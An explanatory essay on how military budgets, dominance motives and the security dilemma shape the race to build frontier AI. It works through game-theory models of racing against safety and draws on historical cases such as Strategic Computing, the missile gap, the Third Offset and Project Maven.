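# Military spending, the pursuit of dominance and the race to build frontier AI

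## What an AI race is and how military motives enter it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which can write, program and reason across many fields. A few companies, usually called AI labs, train these models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known Western labs, and Moonshot is one of several in China. The labs sell access to businesses and the public, and raise very large sums from investors to pay for computing power and staff. Governments buy the labs' products, fund some of the research, write the rules and limit the export of advanced chips. The US and Chinese governments matter most here.

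Much of the discussion of an AI race concerns systems that do not exist yet. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that acts on its own over long periods and matches the most competent humans in every cognitive field. Superintelligence would be far more capable. People who urge their country to race usually assume that such a system would bring a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals.

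The phrase "AI race" covers two contests, one between labs for customers and capital and one between states for power. The contest between labs has no end point, since a company can always win or lose another quarter's sales. The contest between states may have one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum remark that nobody runs a "GDP race", and that a decisive advantage would give an AGI race its end point.

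Commercial competition and national rivalry reinforce each other. Within days of the Chinese company DeepSeek releasing its R1 model in January 2025, the American investor Marc Andreessen had called it a "Sputnik moment", and a commercial product had become a matter of national standing. Companies can also invoke national rivalry for commercial ends. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite OpenAI's argument that certain rules, including some on copyrighted material, would hurt American prospects against China. According to Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, a lab that presents foreign AI as a threat may escape unwanted regulation, gain an edge at home or profit from a conflict.

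Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define an actor as racing only if its main aim in AI is to reach AGI before others. By that definition, they saw no race in mid-2025, because governments were spending relatively little on the most advanced systems, staff still moved between labs and countries, and many developers published their models for anyone to download. A "race dynamic" is a looser idea that requires only that each side speeds up because it expects its rivals to.

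### Four reasons to hurry

The dominance motive is the wish to be ahead of a rival, either for its own sake or for power over the rival. It differs from wanting the technology's benefits, because a country that wants AI for new medicines loses nothing when its neighbour gets them too. The essay Keep the Future Human asserts that certain military and security leaders discuss behind closed doors how to get AGI first, not how to avoid its risks. Outsiders can hardly check this claim. The essay also attributes the urgency partly to a fear that the first country to build AGI might gain a lead nobody could close.

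A state that has no wish to rule others can still join an arms race because it fears falling behind. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Jervis (1978) describes the American debate over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the United States had such a wide margin of safety that a Soviet lead would not endanger it, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly lead to catastrophe.

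Profit motivates labs more than states. A lab that releases a model late may lose customers and, as a result, its next round of investment. Ethics Unwrapped's *Ethical AI* describes the reaction to R1 among American technology companies and investors as a panic about catching up, although many people doubted that China had matched the United States.

The last motive is the belief that a worse actor would otherwise win. A lab may regret the race but still take part because it thinks the likely alternative winner is less careful or less decent. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* summarises the writer Scott Alexander's version of this argument, which is that if people worried about safety try to slow AI down, they will mostly slow the United States, and developers elsewhere will go fast. The argument depends on two factual claims, that the rival would be worse and that it would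 not slow down in return.

### The security dilemma

Fear alone can produce an arms race between states that would both prefer to leave things as they are. In a security dilemma, steps that make one state safer make another feel less safe, so both arm. Jervis gives the example of Britain and Germany before the First World War. Britain needed a fleet large enough to protect its shipping lanes, but any such fleet could also raid Germany's coast, cut its trade and isolate its colonies. When Germany built up its own navy, Britain thought the ships were meant for attack. Jervis thinks the British were right that the German navy was directed against them, but overlooked how exposed Germany already was to the British fleet.

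Frontier AI fits the pattern because the same model can serve a hospital, a cyber-defence team or an attacker. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) calls the military and civilian uses of general-purpose systems nearly indistinguishable. A rival who sees a large new data centre therefore learns little about what its owner intends.

### The rivalry coefficient

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, put the wish to be ahead into a formula. A state $i$ facing a rival $j$ tries to maximise

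$$U_i = m_i - \psi\, m_j$$

Here $m_i$ is the state's AI capability and $m_j$ is its rival's. The three economists measure capability as the share of tasks that AI can do more cheaply than paid workers. The rivalry coefficient $\psi$ (psi) is the weight the state puts on its rival's capability. Earlier models of racing use a related quantity called enmity.

Suppose a state's capability is 0.5 and its rival's is 0.4. With $\psi = 1$, the state's score is the gap between them, 0.1. If the state pauses to work on safety while the rival climbs to 0.6, the score falls to −0.1. With $\psi = 2$, the same pause lowers the score from −0.3 to −0.7. Catalini and colleagues assume that safety work slows the growth of capability, and conclude that each side will cut it to the lowest workable level.

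The conclusion depends heavily on leaving the risk of a catastrophe that would harm both states out of $U_i$. Catalini and colleagues justify this omission by treating defeat as an immediate danger and loss of control over AI as a later one. Without that risk in the formula, an extra 0.1 of capability adds 0.1 to a state's score whatever its rival does and whatever the value of $\psi$. The value of $\psi$ determines whether the two states regret the race afterwards. If both gain 0.2, each score changes by $0.2(1-\psi)$, so both are better off when $\psi$ is below 1 and worse off when it is above 1.

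A high $\psi$ also does not distinguish the pursuit of dominance from fear. A state that wants to subjugate its neighbour and a state that fears being subjugated could both give the neighbour's capability a weight of 2. Payoff tables do distinguish the two motives.

### Two payoff tables

The usual argument for racing treats the contest as a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who argue against it, set it out with the numbers below. Each cell gives A's payoff, then B's, and the numbers show only how each side ranks the outcomes.

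| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Each side therefore does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 2 instead of the 3 they would get if both held back. Nuclear arming can rank the outcomes in the same way. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives an example in which a side loses 1 by building a bomb and takes 2 from its opponent if it gets the bomb first. A side then gets 1 if it builds alone, 0 if neither builds, −1 if both build and −2 if only its opponent builds.

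Katzke and Futerman think a race to superintelligence looks more like a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. The stag hunt comes from an example by Rousseau, in which hunters eat well if they all wait for the stag, but any one of them can spoil the hunt by chasing a rabbit.

| Stag hunt | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

(Katzke and Futerman print the two mixed cells the other way round. Their description of the game only works if the state that races alone gets the 2.)

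If B holds back, A gets 10 by holding back too and only 2 by racing, so restraint is now the best reply to restraint. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back, so racing is still the best reply to racing. The game can settle at either mutual restraint or mutual racing, depending on what each side expects of the other. With these numbers, A does better to hold back whenever it thinks the chance that B will hold back is above one in nine. In the prisoner's dilemma, A does better to race however likely B is to hold back.

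In *The strategy dynamics of collective systems*, Valencia-Romero and Grogan (2024) capture the difference with two subtractions. "Greed" is the payoff from racing against a restrained rival minus the payoff from mutual restraint. "Fear" is the payoff from mutual racing minus the payoff from being the only one to hold back. In the prisoner's dilemma above, greed is 4 − 3 = 1 and fear is 2 − 0 = 2. In the stag hunt, greed is 2 − 10 = −8 and fear is 1 − 0 = 1, so there is fear but no greed.

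Katzke and Futerman's result depends partly on their assumption that states seek survival and not hegemony, which they make because advocates of racing usually defend it on those terms. A strong enough dominance motive overturns the result. Suppose each state subtracts $\psi$ times its rival's payoff from its own. At $\psi = 0.5$, mutual restraint is worth 10 − 5 = 5 and racing alone is worth 2, so the result holds. At $\psi = 0.9$, mutual restraint is worth 10 − 9 = 1 and racing alone is still worth 2. The stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma once $\psi$ passes 0.8, which is a heavy weight to put on a rival's payoff. This fits an older finding in Snidal's *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) that the wish to gain more than the other side obstructs cooperation between two states, but matters much less if the underlying game was not already a prisoner's dilemma,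 and less again with more than two competitors.

Which payoff table describes AI depends mostly on how likely a shared catastrophe is and how bad it would be, and newer models calculate the point at which the applicable table changes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum revise their own table, lowering the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1 because of the added risks and for racing alone from 4 to 3 because a lead may not bring domination. They conclude that racing is no longer dominant, because it now ties with restraint against a restrained rival. However, racing still never does worse than restraint, and it does better against a rival who races. The revision therefore removes the motive to race for an advantage over a restrained rival, but not the motive to race out of fear that the rival will.

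*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a third order of payoffs, in which two players who both develop unsafely earn 2 each per round and two who both develop safely earn 1 each. Game theorists call this a deadlock, because neither player would gain if both switched to safe development. It becomes a dilemma only when the accumulated risk of losing everything is large enough.

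Observers cannot tell from the players' behaviour which game they are in. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, compares the labs to chess champions playing hard at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. Planners can also misread their own situation. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum on railways near the Persian-Afghan border, which compared Britain building alone, Russia building alone and both building. It recommended building but left out the case in which neither side built.

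### What could slow each motive

The remedy for fear of a rival is assurance. Katzke and Futerman describe a government that sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it does not. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. An agreement with inspections that cut the 20% to 5% would reverse the choice without changing the government's values. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly finds that the leader can put safety first if reliable monitoring shows that a rival cannot deploy AGI for a long time.

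Researchers disagree about how well monitoring can work. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) points out that AGI development takes place inside commercial clouds, where outsiders can see little, and that even a rumour of a rival's breakthrough could set off a crisis. Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful because they expect a superintelligence project to need the largest data centres. They concede that this could change if developers learn to spread training over many sites.

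Assurance does little to restrain a competitor seeking dominance, and can encourage it, because a rival known to be holding back is the easiest to overtake. Restraining such a competitor requires reducing the gain from winning or increasing the penalty for racing. Jervis lists both among the things that make cooperation more likely. He adds that the prisoner's dilemma becomes more like the stag hunt when it is repeated indefinitely, because each side can respond to the other's last move.

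Firms that race for profit respond to liability and to rules that bind every competitor. In the model of Catalini and colleagues, firms that pay nothing for the harm their AI systems cause cut their spending on checks to the minimum, and they check more as their liability rises. Addressing the belief that a worse actor would otherwise win the race requires evidence about that particular rival or a commitment from it. A promise by the more careful party to slow down alone does not address that belief.

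### How military influence reaches the labs

Defence budgets are the most visible way military motives enter the AI race. They pay for research, equipment and computing power, and companies can see from them what the armed forces will want to buy later. In the United States, the administration sends Congress a budget request, but the money isn't available until Congress has appropriated it, which it does separately from authorising programmes. Spending also gives some people an interest in further spending. Jervis observes that even states content with the existing order find it harder to cooperate when a military-industrial complex leads them to value weapons for their own sake. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. At the end of that year, Katzke and Futerman judged that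 the idea had not yet had much influence on military and industrial policy.

Government contracts with labs directly connect the two races. They offer a lab revenue from a customer whose main worry is a foreign rival. If the lab turns the work down, a competitor may take it, which gives the labs a small dilemma of their own. The figure in a contract announcement is often the most the government may pay, and actual payments can be far lower.

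Governments have power even over labs that sell nothing to the armed forces. A state can restrict the export of chips or models, set conditions on what it buys, or exclude a supplier from public work. It can use these powers to speed up a lab's work or slow it down. A lab deciding whether to cooperate with the military may therefore consider what the state might do if it refuses, as well as what it could gain from military budgets and contracts.

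### What counts as safety investment

Safety investment here means the staff, computing power and testing time that a lab devotes to preventing its models from causing serious harm, and the releases it delays for that purpose. Delays count, although no budget shows them, because a month of waiting can cost a lab more than its testers' salaries. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) treats safety as a tax on capability because checks and staged deployment slow progress as well as reduce risk.

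Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report the counterargument that slowing the frontier would also slow some safety work, because safety researchers need advanced models to study and may later use them as research assistants. Pledges are a poor measure of how much companies invest in safety. OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured to a team working on the control of superintelligent systems. It disbanded the team in 2024 and never kept the promise, according to press reports that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite.

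## Military funding and the first warnings of a race, 1983 to 2021

The US armed forces funded AI research decades before any lab had a model to sell. Much of the money came from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which set up a computing office in 1962. In 1983 the agency began Strategic Computing, a ten-year programme that tied AI research to particular military machines.

### Strategic Computing

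In its 1983 plan, *Strategic Computing*, DARPA promised a vehicle that could drive itself, a "pilot's associate" to help fly a combat aircraft, and software to help manage the battles of an aircraft-carrier group. According to *Computer technology*, in Issues in Science and Technology, the agency meant these to appeal to the Army, the Air Force and the Navy respectively.

DARPA argued that American forces would have to hold off larger ones, and that the computers they relied on could not cope with surprises. It gave the example of a radar used in a recent conflict to track aircraft automatically. The other side had the same radar and sent in aircraft in groups of four that split up as they came over the horizon. The radar jittered around the midpoint of the group until it lost all four. Programmers needed several days to fix the fault, even working as fast as they could.

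Under the plan, the first five years would cost about $600 million, starting with $50 million in fiscal 1984, $95 million in 1985 and $150 million in 1986. The three machines would receive only $6 million of the first year's money and $27 million of the third year's. Most of the rest would go to chips, computers and AI methods such as speech recognition and machine vision. DARPA expected these technologies to have large civilian markets as well.

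*Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history of the programme, traces this mixture to two officials. Robert Kahn, who ran the computing office, wanted to strengthen American computer research and see what uses emerged. Robert Cooper, the agency's director, thought Congress would pay only for products. He tied the programme to President Reagan's military build-up and to worry in Congress about Japan's Fifth Generation project, a government effort to build intelligent computers. The military machines were therefore partly a way to persuade Congress to fund research that Kahn wanted anyway.

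The programme never got its planned funding. It spent only $68.2 million in 1985, largely because work on some advanced chips moved to Reagan's missile-defence programme. For 1986 the administration asked Congress for $142 million, but only $104 million was available after Congress cut military research and a new deficit law forced cuts across the government. Reagan exempted missile defence from those cuts, which made them deeper elsewhere. DARPA's new leaders also had other priorities, including an aerospace plane that took $100 million in 1987.

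AI then lost funding a second time, for a different reason. Jack Schwartz, a mathematician who took over the computing office in 1987, thought the field lacked the basic ideas it needed and compared the effort to rowing to the moon. By 1989 he had cut the office's spending on AI and robotics from $47 million to less than $31 million. He also cancelled the self-driving vehicle and put more hope in parallel computers.

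By 1993 DARPA had spent an extra $1 billion on the programme and had not achieved machine intelligence. But one Navy system took 90 minutes to do a planning job that usually took staff 15 hours, and speech recognition met or exceeded its goals. Machine vision and general-purpose expert systems, which encode a specialist's knowledge as rules, were the biggest disappointments. Military money and foreign competition could not make up for methods that did not work yet. The Japanese project was also weaker than Congress had feared. Roland and Shiman note that even some of the programme's supporters thought it had been on the wrong track before the United States responded to it.

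### The missile gap

A generation earlier, American officials had misjudged a rival when far more was at stake. In August 1957 the Soviet Union successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Weeks later it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The CIA had been estimating Soviet missile progress since 1954, but according to *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), the fear that the Soviet programme had overtaken the American one began in 1957. The supposed Soviet lead became known as the missile gap.

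The estimates rose quickly. According to the encyclopaedia article *Missile gap*, an American intelligence estimate of August 1958 concluded that the Soviet Union could have 100 ICBMs in 1960 and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962. By early 1960 the agencies had settled on a range of 140–200 missiles on launchers by mid-1961, according to the Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate*. The CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) show that they disagreed widely within and around that range.

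| Who made the estimate in 1960 | Soviet ICBMs, mid-1961 | Soviet ICBMs, mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force | 200 | 700 |
| CIA | 150 | 400 |
| Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |

In *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (September 1961), the agencies cited new information and cut their estimate of current Soviet strength to 10–25 launchers. That was still too high, since Day's *Of myths and missiles* gives the true number as four. The CIA's 1960 figure for mid-1961 was almost 40 times that number, and the Air Force's was 50 times that number.

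Part of the error came from treating the 1958 estimate of Soviet "technical and industrial capability" as a forecast of what the Soviet Union would build. In April 1960 a working group of intelligence officers reported that the Soviet Union had only one operational ICBM site, which contradicted the estimate then in force, but the sharp revision came 17 months later. The Air Force, which operated America's own ICBMs and stood to gain most from building more, gave the highest figures.

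Politicians also used the missile gap. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* concludes that John F. Kennedy consistently misdescribed the strategic trend while running for president. Day rejects the common excuse that officials withheld the facts from Kennedy until he took office. A CIA draft, *Intelligence Aspects of the "Missile Gap"* (1968), concedes that the estimates contributed to the crisis but denies that they caused it. It blames the impression that a Soviet surge had made on analysts, legislators and the public. The agency had an interest in reaching that conclusion, though the political record partly supports it.

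RealClearHistory's *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare* (2021) says the scare helped set patterns in the nuclear arms race that persisted beyond the Cold War. The United States kept building missiles after September 1961 and had 1,000 new Minutemen in place by 1967. The false estimates can't explain all of that build-up, since most of the missiles went into service after the government knew the truth. By then the programmes had budgets, factories and supporters in Congress, and the Soviet Union had begun a real build-up.

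Wohlstetter (1974), an American nuclear strategist, warned against drawing too broad a lesson. He pointed out that the United States overestimated Soviet missiles for about three years and then underestimated Soviet deployments for much longer, while its own strategic budgets fell from their 1956–1961 peak. The missile gap is good evidence that a country can race against a lead that does not exist, but poor evidence that feared leads are usually imaginary.

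### The Third Offset

In November 2014 Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel announced an effort to keep the American military ahead through technology. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hagel Unveils Defense Innovation Initiative* reports that he compared it with the nuclear build-up of the 1950s, which was meant to offset the Soviet Union's larger conventional forces. The plan became known as the Third Offset.

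Hagel's deputy, Robert Work, explained the term a year later in a public conversation that the Department of Defense published as *Reagan Defense Forum*. He said that against a great power, the United States looks for an advantage that makes the enemy's numbers matter less and never tries to match them "tank for tank". The first offset was tactical nuclear weapons and the second, from 1975, was precision-guided weapons.

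Work thought the second advantage was running out. In *An Interview with Robert O. Work* (Eliason, 2017), he listed three problems. Most American forces are based at home, so an opponent fighting near its own territory would start with more forces in the area. China and Russia had nearly caught up in building networks that find targets and guide missiles to them over long distances. They had also invested heavily in cyber, electronic and anti-satellite weapons that could disable the American networks.

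The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers, recommended putting AI and autonomous systems into those networks. According to Work, its members said they could not prove that AI had reached a turning point but believed it had. Work expected learning machines to respond to cyberattacks and incoming missiles faster than people could. Other machines would advise commanders, support individual soldiers or fight alongside crewed vehicles, and some weapons would act autonomously. He especially favored teams of people and machines, citing a 2005 chess tournament in which two amateurs with three ordinary computers beat grandmasters and supercomputers.

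The first full budget was small compared with these ambitions. Defense News' *Defense Department Budget $18B Over FYDP for Third Offset* (2016) reported that the Pentagon requested $3.6 billion for fiscal 2017, about 5% of its total research and development request. It planned to spend $18 billion over several years, including $3 billion each for collaboration between people and machines and for undersea warfare. These totals are imprecise because the budget system had no label for Third Offset projects, as the Pentagon's comptroller admitted.

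Work presented the strategy as deterrence, but he also wanted superiority. In *Defense Innovation and Research* (2017), his testimony to a Senate subcommittee, he regretted that American "technical dominance" was eroding and asked for an "unfair competitive advantage" so that American troops would never face an equal. He called this the essence of deterrence. A Chinese or Russian planner could reasonably have read it as a threat, which is how the security dilemma works. Work also told his 2015 audience that he judged great powers by their capabilities, not their intentions. This is a cautious rule for a defence planner, but estimates of capability can be wrong, and the belief in a missile gap came partly from such errors.

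He thought any lead would be temporary, not a decisive strategic advantage, because rivals would copy it quickly and the most useful technology came from companies that sold to everyone. The Pentagon therefore had to get commercial AI into service faster than its competitors, and it needed Silicon Valley to do that.

### Project Maven and Google's pledge

In April 2017 Work set up the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, better known as Project Maven. The armed forces were collecting more images than analysts could review, so the team was to bring in machine-learning tools to help. Google supplied software that could pick out objects such as vehicles in drone footage.

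Most of Google's staff learned of the work only in early 2018. About 4,000 signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, arguing that the company should not be in the business of war and asking for a written policy against building warfare technology. Around a dozen resigned. Google executives had told staff that the contract was worth only $9 million, but internal emails that reached the press showed that the sales team hoped the work would grow to $250 million a year.

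In June 2018 Google said it would not renew the contract. Days later Pichai published AI principles that included a promise not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that broke international norms. The principles still allowed other military work, such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. Google dropped the pledge on weapons in 2025.

The protest changed what Google did, but the Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, including the data company Palantir. The staff had still shown that engineers, because they were scarce, could harm a company that took military contracts.

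### Fear of domination at OpenAI

Before the protesters at Google worried about what an army might do with AI, OpenAI's founders had worried about Google itself. In May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. Google had bought DeepMind, then the leading AGI company, the year before. Altman's reasoning is an early example of joining a race because a worse actor might otherwise win.

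By September 2017 OpenAI's founders were negotiating over a company that could raise more money than the original non-profit, and Musk wanted control of it. Two other founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, objected in an email to Musk and Altman. They wrote that OpenAI existed partly to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create one, and concluded that it made no sense to build a structure in which Musk could become a dictator. Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. The email became public in 2024 through his lawsuit against the company.

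The email came from one side of a fight over control, so it is weak evidence of what Musk or Hassabis intended. It is better evidence of what the writers feared, because they did not write it for the public. Fear of domination was one reason the founders started OpenAI, and within two years it also led to distrust among them.

In its Charter of April 2018, OpenAI said it was concerned that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for safety precautions. It therefore said it would stop competing with another project and start assisting it if that project shared OpenAI's values, took safety seriously and came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

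The promise was unusual for a company, but OpenAI would decide when it applied, judging whether a rival's values and safety were good enough and how close the rival was to success. It left the details to later agreements. The clause also did not cover a rival that OpenAI distrusted. The founders had entered the race because they distrusted a rival, so the Charter was least useful where the pressure to race was strongest.

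### The 2021 commission

Concern in Washington about falling behind grew, particularly after China's government announced in 2017 that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, with Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, as chair and Work as vice-chair.

In its final report, published in March 2021, the commission warned that the United States was not prepared to defend itself or compete in an age of AI. It asked for federal spending on non-defence AI research to double every year, from $2 billion in fiscal 2022 to $32 billion in 2026. It also wanted the Pentagon to spend at least $8 billion a year on AI research and development, and the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in making advanced chips.

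Most of the proposed growth was therefore civilian, although the commission justified it largely by national security. Cooper had made a similar case for Strategic Computing. The commission was more open about the danger of haste than DARPA had been in 1983. It devoted a chapter to the risks of AI in warfare and called for much better testing, but said that Russia and China would probably field less carefully tested systems.

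### Was it an arms race?

In 2015, prominent AI and robotics scientists predicted in an open letter that an arms race would be "virtually inevitable" if any major military power pushed ahead with AI weapons. The phrase had reached presidential politics by late 2019, when the candidate Andrew Yang claimed in a Democratic debate that the United States was losing "the AI arms race" to China (Foreign Policy, 2019).

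Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh thought such language was dangerous. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), they distinguished the harm done by talk of a race from the harm done by an actual race or by somebody winning it. Talk alone could make people feel insecure, encourage them to neglect safety, make it harder to discuss the technology across borders and even start a race. They urged researchers to present AI as a shared project for the common good.

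The missile gap supports their concern that a mistaken belief can start real competition. But playing down a real race could also leave a government unprepared, so their concern is not a reason to avoid the word "race" when it is accurate.

Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, tested the label "arms race" against a definition that the political scientist Michael Wallace had proposed in 1979. Wallace required abnormally fast growth in military spending by two or more countries at the same time. He put normal growth at 4–5% a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at more than 10%. The growth had to come from the military rivalry, not from domestic causes. The countries also had to have roughly comparable power and closely connected foreign and defence policies.

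Scharre accepted that the United States and China arguably met the conditions about power and policy, but their spending did not fit the label of an arms race. One estimate put American military research and development on AI at $5 billion in fiscal 2020, about 0.7% of a defence budget of more than $700 billion. Private companies spent far more, but mostly not on weapons. He added that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile.

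Wallace's test suits battleships better than AI. If the Pentagon had doubled its AI spending in a year, total defence spending would have risen by less than 1%. Raising the total by 10% through AI alone would have taken about $70 billion more. A country could therefore transform its forces with AI without coming near Wallace's threshold. The threshold would be much easier to cross if analysts applied it to AI spending alone. That spending would have to grow by about 10% a year to go from $5 billion to the commission's $8 billion in five years.

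Scharre thought the competition was risky even though it was not an arms race. He described a security dilemma in which each side automates more of its forces to keep up with the other, until battles move too fast for people to control. He also feared that armed forces would rush AI into service before testing it properly. His example was the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Under schedule pressure, its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect. In 2000, that effect caused a crash that killed 19 service members. Deadlines can lead developers to cut testing even without a close foreign competitor, and a race would add to the pressure.

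Spending is the condition most likely to have changed since 2021, because American budget requests for AI and autonomous systems have grown well beyond $5 billion. Scharre's point about private money is also weaker now that the leading labs sell general-purpose models to armed forces. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* still objects that profit drives the competition and that the leading companies are not building weapons, but a model can be useful to an army even if its developer did not intend it as a weapon.

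Official language has changed too. Scharre had advised governments not to talk of an arms race, in case rivals took such talk as a reason to skip tests. Lawfare quotes a later defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declaring that military AI will be a race in which "speed wins", and that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not fully follow human intentions. The cause of the spending is still the hardest of Wallace's conditions to settle. Investors would pay for much of frontier AI even if there were no military rival, and neither American nor Chinese budgets separate what each country spends because of the other from what it would have spent anyway.

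## The first models of racing against safety, 2013 to 2023

Scharre's worry that rivals would skip tests depends on whether competitors gain by being less careful, not on whether the contest is called an arms race. Between 2013 and 2023 a handful of researchers used game theory to work out when carelessness gives a competitor an advantage. They had almost no data on how AI developers behave, so their models show only what follows from certain assumptions, and several of the best-known results reverse when one assumption changes.

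### Racing to the Precipice

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ (mu), with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. Whatever precautions the losers took, the winner's AI works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1-s$, where $s$ is the winner's safety level.

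A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's safe success at $1-e$, where the loss $e$ is called enmity. A team does not mind who wins if $e = 0$, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if $e = 1$. Armstrong and colleagues leave out values above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

The simplest case has two teams that know each other's capability. Call the gap between them $D$, and suppose the leader chooses safety $s$. The trailing team can overtake only by choosing a safety level below $s - D$. If it does so by the smallest possible margin, it wins and its AI works with probability $s - D$, so overtaking is worth $s - D$. If it lets the leader win, it gets $1-e$ with probability $s$, which is worth $(1-e)s$. Overtaking therefore pays when

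$$s - D > (1-e)s, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad es > D$$

The leader loses the race if it goes above $s = D/e$. Going below that level would only add risk, because the leader would win anyway. So it chooses $D/e$, or 1 if $D/e$ is more than 1.

With a gap of 0.3 and enmity of $e = 1$, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the risk of disaster is 70%. With $e = 0.5$, safety doubles to 0.6 and the risk falls to 40%. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.8, the trailing team would get 0.4 by letting it win and almost 0.5 by overtaking, so it would overtake. At 0.6, both choices are worth 0.3 to the trailing team, so it would gain nothing by overtaking. Once enmity falls to 0.3, the leader can be completely safe without being overtaken.

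Armstrong and colleagues barely explain this result, but Emery-Xu, Park and Trager confirmed it in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023) by deriving it as a special case of a more general model. They also worked out that the trailing team chooses a safety level of $(1-e)D/e$, or 0.3 in the second example. This makes its score equal to the leader's. The trailing team never wins, but its presence stops the leader from being any safer.

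### More teams and more information

Averaging over all the capabilities that chance might hand out gives the overall risk. When capability ranges from 0 to 1, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues produce these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
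| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more risk. When capabilities are public, the leader's safety depends on its gap over the second-place team, which shrinks as teams are added, from an average of one third with two teams to one sixth with five. More teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability, because weak teams then take the most risk and are less likely to win against many rivals than against one. This effect matters only if capability counts for much more than precautions. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to 1.3%.

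Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that complete ignorance is never more dangerous than knowledge. A team that knows nothing cannot tell whether dropping a precaution would win it the race or only add risk to a victory it would have had anyway. The researchers thought this case was close to the AI research of 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was.

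Whether it is safer for teams to know their rivals' capabilities as well as their own depends on the model's parameters. In the table, public knowledge is never riskier than private knowledge. But if μ is 2, with two teams and $e = 1$, the risk is 33% when each team knows only its own capability and 42% when each also knows its rival's. In the private case, a winner that takes risks must be weak, so all its rivals must be weak too. In the public case, the second team only has to be close behind. As the range of capability widens, a close second becomes rare much more slowly than a field of weak teams.

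### When the better competitor can lose

The model makes a tiny lead as good as a huge one, because the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues replaced this certainty with a probability. If $k_i$ and $k_j$ are the scores of two states, the first wins with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-m(k_i-k_j)}}$$

Here $e$ is the mathematical constant (about 2.72), not enmity, and $m$ is the race's decisiveness. A competitor with a lead of 0.3 wins 57% of the time when $m = 1$, 82% when $m = 5$ and 99.8% when $m = 20$.

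Decisive races are usually more dangerous, because states gain little by dropping precautions if luck will settle the outcome. Decisiveness also changes the effect of information. Two states that learn each other's capability may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut safety drastically. In the main example of Emery-Xu and colleagues, with μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge until decisiveness, $m$, reaches about 6, and more dangerous after that. With the same settings and a certain winner, the 2013 formulas give a risk of just under 50% whether knowledge is public or private. In this example, then, public knowledge adds risk when the outcome is fairly predictable but not certain.

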